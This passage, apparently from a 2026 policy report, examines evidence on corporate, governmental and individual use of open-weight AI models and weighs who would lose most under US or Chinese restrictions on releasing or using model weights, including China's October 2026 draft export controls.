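The best-known figure on corporate users is from Hugging Face, which reported in March 2026 that more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts. 鉅亨網 later reported that more than half of them were deploying models through the platform. This is evidence that large companies are interested in open models, but a company can also open an account to publish a model, reserve its name or let two engineers experiment. The Fortune 500 also includes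 companies that make or sell AI technology, such as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Hugging Face's spring analysis has no matching figure for ministries or armed forces, so it can't be used to compare companies with governments.

The share of downloads going to models made by "unaffiliated" developers grew from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, while the share going to industry's models fell from about 70 per cent to 37. These figures don't show whether individuals do more of the downloading. A bank that downloads a volunteer's compressed copy of Qwen adds to the unaffiliated share. Governments are also hard to find among model makers, because Longpre and colleagues sort them into companies, universities, non-profits, communities and individual users. A state-funded project such as Switzerland's Apertus would probably count as a university's work.

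The size of the models people download is a clue to what they can afford. In Hugging Face's August analysis, models with fewer than a billion parameters had 83 per cent of all-time downloads, while those above 100 billion had 1 per cent. traeai's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) repeats Hugging Face's conclusion that small models "still dominate real-world usage". Among language models alone, Lambert and Brand find that models under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which at 4 bits each take up about 0.2 GB, small enough to fit on an ordinary phone.

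Most downloads are of small models that don't require a large budget, so a small firm, a student or a clinic could be behind any of them. But automated tests also download small models most, because they load quickly. A single download of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model can serve a whole organisation, and an organisation with enough hardware to run it may make few further downloads. The largest models' 1 per cent share of downloads therefore probably understates their share of use, including use by governments that can afford the servers.

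Newer data from Hugging Face show each coding agent's monthly share of all coding-agent traffic. These agents can search for models and download them without a person clicking anything. Claude Code's share was 67.8 per cent in April 2026, 6.4 per cent in May and 44.4 per cent in July. Swings that large suggest that a few heavy users or projects can dominate a month's traffic. In June, more than a third of the traffic came from unknown agents. The data identify the tool but not the user's employer, so they cannot show whether the user works for a government or a company.

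Surveys can at least show where people work and what they have put into production. In the developer survey that Mozilla used, 79 per cent of respondents used open models, but only 51 per cent of those users had put them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Nearly half of the open-model users were therefore still experimenting or had given up, yet their downloads would count as much as those behind a working product.

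### Counting government use

Government use is easier to count by project than by download. CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects is the widest count described so far, but it doesn't measure how much people use the results. Downloads are a poor measure of use too, because they can far outnumber deployments. Apertus has 4 million downloads and about 70 known outside deployments, or some 57,000 downloads per deployment. Even if there were a hundred times as many deployments, there would be more than 500 downloads for each.

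US civilian agencies publish a more systematic source, inventories of their AI uses. These could show how many uses depend on open weights if the entries named the underlying model. But a tool that five analysts try once can take up as much space in an inventory as one that handles a million benefit claims. The inventories also leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so they can't be used to test claims of secret military use. Chinese procurement notices cover some military uses, but they list only what was requested.

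Each source leaves out some users. Hugging Face's statistics omit copies made inside private networks and downloads from other hubs such as ModelScope, which matters especially for Chinese companies and agencies. OpenRouter's data omit self-hosted models and customers who buy directly from a developer, so they miss air-gapped military use entirely and much of the use at large companies. Lists of government projects exclude private firms by design. The sources use different units, so their errors don't cancel out.

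### Data that could settle the question

Hugging Face could answer part of the question with information it probably already has. It counts one download per user per day, so it must have some way to tell users apart. It has also reported that models are typically most used in the regions where their makers are based, so it can tell which region at least some users are in. It could group downloads by type of account or network, such as company, university or public agency, and publish only the totals. This would give the first direct comparison between ordinary firms and ministries, though it would not reveal an intelligence service that downloaded through a home connection.

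Hosting companies know who pays them, so a cloud company with separate contracts for government customers could report how many tokens open models process in each sector. Organisations that host models themselves would have to keep their own records of each model's name, the number of active users and the tokens processed each month. A government could add these records to its inventory of AI uses and give the classified total to a parliamentary committee.

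Comparing use only by the number of tokens processed would favour companies, because a company's customer service assistant can process far more text than a government analyst working on a few intercepted messages. A fair comparison would also need to record what each organisation would have used without the open model, to distinguish money saved from new abilities.

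## Who would lose most if new releases were restricted

Nobody records what organisations would use if they had no open-weight models, but the 2026 disputes over restricting AI give some evidence. In one dispute, over closed models, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that the order came as an unpublished letter and that a second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while only approved American institutions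 could use Mythos.

The order did not affect people who ran open-weight models on their own machines. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". An article in Lawfare treats all three announcements as responses to Washington. Large models take longer than a few days to train, so the order probably influenced the marketing more than the models.

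Nobody can take back published weights, so a restriction can only stop developers from publishing new models or forbid certain people to use existing ones. These two kinds of rule would hurt different groups.

### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep watching for risks. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted any model with published weights. *The open weight paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that, for now, the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

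A model trained on American-controlled chips came under the export rule unless its maker published the weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this exemption gave countries with limited access to American technology a reason to invest in open models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, said open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and therefore had "geostrategic value" (quoted in Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*).

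After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials considered barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also floated sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In August, CNAS (2026) argued that the Chinese military's use of these models threatens Americans, and that the models' spread among US firms is displacing American developers of open models. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, told Rogin and Frankel that closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI would not be enough, and that the United States also had to lead on open ones.

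The US government has not adopted a general ban on open releases. In August 2026 it decided to leave open models out of federal testing, and by early December Congress had passed none of the major bills on frontier AI. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If such a law covered open weights, the government would have power over Nvidia's next Nemotron model but very little over Moonshot's next Kimi.

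### The industry letter and Meta's change of course

American companies argued against restrictions in a letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They say open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data and of whatever they teach a model about their business. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they are released, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared training data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

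The letter's list of signatories grew from nearly 150 to more than 250. It includes AI buyers such as DoorDash, Coinbase and Uber, military contractors such as Palantir and EdgeRunner AI, and OpenAI, which is missing from Nvidia's security alliance. But signing was free and did not commit a company to publish a model, so the list is better evidence of what companies want than of what they depend on. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out mixed motives. For example, the letter defends distillation as a normal technique, although OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms.

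Meta signed too, although in April 2026 it had launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. No law required Meta to withhold them. Developers who had built on Llama kept their copies but could no longer count on a successor, despite Meta's later promise to open Muse Spark.

National projects had chosen Llama more often than any other base model, so Meta's decision to stop publishing models could have hurt them badly. But Alibaba, Google and Mistral were still publishing theirs, and Singapore had already moved to Alibaba's Qwen. A government can cope when one supplier stops publishing, but it would have much more trouble if the leading Chinese developers all stopped at once, since few others publish models as strong.

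### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded a few days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Anthropic also described two dangers it considers more important than American firms' use of Chinese models.

Amodei thinks the greater danger is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to China's armed forces and security ministry. Amodei also worries that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Open models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, since nobody can monitor their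 use or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't prevent such attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

Anthropic therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei agrees with the companies that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disputes their claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might make a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years.

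The Hindustan Times objects that these measures favour whoever already owns the computing power. Anthropic sells only closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, though Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Brookings argues more generally that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones.

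Anthropic's measures could also reduce the supply of good free models without banning any. Amodei expects chip controls and action against distillation to hold back Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models. If he is right, the next free models available to a Brazilian city or a small American firm would be weaker as a result. The gain in security may justify that loss, but most of those affected would not be the governments that worry Amodei.

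### China's draft rules of October 2026

China can limit Chinese releases more directly. On 8 July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Nine days later, Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source and, in the same speech, called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. By August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a policy forming in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

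The ministry published a draft on 16 October. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The licence requirement would cover the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and architecture, if a model meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
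- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

Accounts differ on how the conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the restricted models as those trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category of sensitive information, that also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would then be covered only if it was trained on such data. But two law firm publications, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), treat important data as a separate ground for control, so K3's size would be enough. The law firms' reading is more likely to be correct, since Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains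 that the important-data entry has its own exceptions, which don't apply to the size and ranking conditions.

The parameter threshold matters most for now. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI data showing that only four Chinese models have passed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. No released Chinese model is estimated to have used 10²⁶ operations in training, and the largest used about a fifth of that. Because K3 uses only 104 billion parameters at a time, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that level, more than four times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3.

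The ranking condition is the vaguest, because it refers to well-known testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China and abroad, without naming them. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives. A cheap, popular model could therefore need a licence even if several others are more capable.

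### Exemptions and automatic licences

The draft controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, according to ministry answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A developer that wants to publish a restricted model would receive an automatic licence, which the ministry says would allow export almost as soon as the company reports it. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through an app or programming interface without a licence. A Chinese company that installs a restricted model on infrastructure abroad would count as exporting technology, but it could qualify for an automatic licence if it owns the cloud.

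These distinctions would affect a ministry or bank that wants to keep a model on its own machines, but would hardly affect a customer who only wants answers from a Chinese company's servers. If Beijing refused licences, Moonshot could still sell access to its models, but its foreign customers would have to send their data to Moonshot or find another model.

Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that there is no procedure yet for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. At that speed, Moonshot could have applied for a licence when it launched K3 on 16 July and received it on 30 July, three days after it published the weights. A three-day delay wouldn't matter much to users. Colville expects open releases to continue and thinks the ministry mainly wants to monitor them, but warns that it could later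 use the same procedure to delay or block a release.

One part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. In the first known cases, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing deals abroad by 22 October, according to a state broadcaster's account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The government had good reason to publicise quick approvals while it was collecting comments, so these two cases don't guarantee it would treat a more sensitive model the same way.

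Comments closed on 15 November. No final rules had appeared by 20 November, when Akin said it was still unsettled which technologies the rules would cover and which activities companies must register. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for published material gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Developers could also keep future models just below 2 trillion parameters, but Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion.

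### Is China closing the door?

Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which CNAS published in October in response to the draft, analyses what the draft would mean for AI sovereignty. It sees a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models and warns foreign governments and companies about it. The concern is reasonable, because anyone who builds a service on Qwen or Kimi expects better versions later, and those versions would now need a licence.

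The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, by contrast, argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* had already observed in August that the Chinese government could stop releases, through the law or by other means. If so, the draft adds less to Beijing's power than it seems to. It does make that power easier to use, because officials would know about each release in advance and could refuse one licence without threatening a whole company.

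The evidence so far fits Thorbecke's reading better than the view that access is closing. The draft exempts published models and offers automatic licences, and two major developers registered and published within a week. Still, foreign users should consider Chilukuri's warning when planning several years ahead. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), published before the draft, similarly advised developers that Chinese open models are not about to disappear, but that they should not assume every future release will be open.

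### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues in Lawfare that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A hosted model is one such point because its owner can switch it off, as the June order shows. For an open model, the developer's own government can act before publication, as China now proposes. The US government can't do that to a Chinese developer. According to Cheung and Wang, Beijing's support for open weights partly exploits the lack of American legal tools against published weights.

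Rules aimed at apps also don't cover downloaded models. Italy's data regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, and Australia barred the app from official devices. The Atlantic Council notes that these measures address an app that sends users' text to China, so they don't apply to a model running on the user's own hardware.

The US government has more influence over chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on what CNAS calls remote access by Chinese companies, presumably their use of American chips in data centres outside China. A rule like this can slow the training of future models but can't affect models that people have already downloaded.

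Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and the people who adapt them have spread innovation around the world. Khawam's claim is less ambitious than the one Just Security disputes. A six-month delay could still help defenders, though everyone who wanted the model for ordinary work would have to wait too.

### Existing copies and future models

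Downloaded copies of K3 would lose value as newer models appeared. If no better open model followed K3, the present lag of four to eight months behind closed models would grow to 16 to 20 months by July 2027, assuming closed models kept improving at the same pace. That would matter far more to a security team facing attackers with newer models than to a service that summarises complaints.

The table below compares two possible restrictions. Its entries are judgements based on the alternatives each group has and on the assumption that American companies will keep publishing models about as often as they do now.

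| Group | If China stopped publishing its largest models | If Washington barred US firms from using Chinese weights | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | Keep existing copies but get no successors | Lose existing copies as well | American or European open models; closed models at a higher price |
| Chinese military | Almost no loss | No loss | Chinese models supplied privately |
| US military | Little direct loss | Little direct loss | American open models; closed models on secure servers |
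| States without a leading developer | Keep existing copies but get no successors | No direct loss | Older or smaller models; foreign services |
| Individual developers | Lose the largest new models but keep small ones | Depends on whether the ban covers private use | Small models; cheap closed services |

### States without a leading developer

A halt to Chinese releases would most hurt states that want a near-frontier model under their own control, including rich democracies. Rakuten AI 3.0 had some state funding and was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026. It turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Japanese government also helped pay for a model by the company Abeja that is built on Qwen. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam,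 2026) describes uncertainty about future releases among firms in India that use DeepSeek and Qwen.

These states could rent an American closed model, but the events of June made that less attractive. At the G7 summit that month, France's President Macron warned that an American off switch would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, speaking at a CNAS event, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models after the order, at least on the margin. If China then restricted its releases too, these states would have to choose between a foreign service and a weaker model whose weights they could hold, such as one from Mistral or Switzerland's Apertus project.

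China could also treat some countries better than others. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China's commerce ministry has promised easier exports for technology sharing and training among the organization's members. This gives Beijing a way to reward governments that join, though the ministry hasn't said that non-members would wait longer for model weights.

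Another article in Lawfare compares open weights to the telecoms equipment that China sold cheaply to poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The comparison fits contracts like Huawei's in Africa, where the supplier also provides the servers, better than a ministry running Qwen on its own machines.

### American firms

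A ban on using Chinese weights would hurt American firms more than a halt to new releases, because it would take away models they already use. As a rough guide to the cost, Nagle and Yue estimate that switching to closed models would have cost users of open models at most $1.23 billion in 2025. The figure would probably be higher now because use has grown, but a ban on Chinese models alone would still let firms use American and European open models.

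Large firms such as DoorDash could adapt fairly quickly. A start-up that has built its whole product on a fine-tuned Qwen would have more difficulty, because it would have fewer staff to repeat the training and testing on another model. Thorbecke also expects start-ups and research institutions to be hit especially hard if China cuts off the supply.

Firms would also lose some privacy. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* uses the case to show that the provider of a cloud service controls its customers' records. Even at the same price, a closed model would be worse than an open one for a company with valuable trade secrets.

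American open models are the obvious replacement, but Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that firms can't plan around them because their makers release them voluntarily and irregularly. It proposes giving the leading laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. This would reduce the harm from either kind of restriction, but only if the laboratories valued the legal protection enough to accept the competition. They don't currently publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

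### Individual developers and researchers

Most individuals use models far smaller than the Chinese draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters. The Atlantic Council describes new laptops with up to 128 GB of memory that can run models of about 120 billion parameters, around a seventeenth of the threshold. A small model would need a licence only if it met the ranking condition or one of the draft's rules on data and dangerous abilities. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed but promised smaller open versions, which suggests that hobbyists could still get new models even if the largest ones disappeared from the hubs.

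People who use small models would lose something indirectly, because volunteers can distil a large model into small ones most freely when they have its weights. Independent researchers would lose more, because some safety research requires direct access to weights. They could still study K3, but their findings might not apply to newer models that only the makers can examine.

### The American and Chinese militaries

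The American military is unlikely to put Chinese models on its secret networks, so it would lose little if China stopped publishing them. Limits on American releases would affect it more. Agencies that use Nvidia's Nemotron through Palantir keep ownership of the resulting weights. If Nvidia stopped publishing new versions, the Pentagon could pay for a private copy or use closed models on classified systems, but it would have less bargaining power against a supplier that wanted to set conditions. A small contractor such as EdgeRunner AI might not be able to afford a private copy. In 2024, CSIS raised the possibility that regulating commercial AI could affect defence production.

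The Chinese military would lose least. An American ban on use by US firms would not affect it, and neither would China's draft export controls, since export controls don't stop Chinese companies from supplying the Chinese military. Under the tiered system that Cheung and Wang describe, the most sensitive models would remain available only in China. China also has a policy of preparing for foreign restrictions. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Beijing promotes domestic suppliers even when this causes short-term shortages, and may fear foreign technology that another country could cut off in a conflict.

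Tighter chip controls could hurt the Chinese military more than restrictions on releases would, because it needs chips to run models and its suppliers need them to train better ones. But those suppliers also make the models that Singapore, Rio de Janeiro and many American firms download for free. The military could still get whatever its suppliers managed to build, while ministries and start-ups abroad would get it only if the suppliers chose to publish it and Beijing allowed the release.
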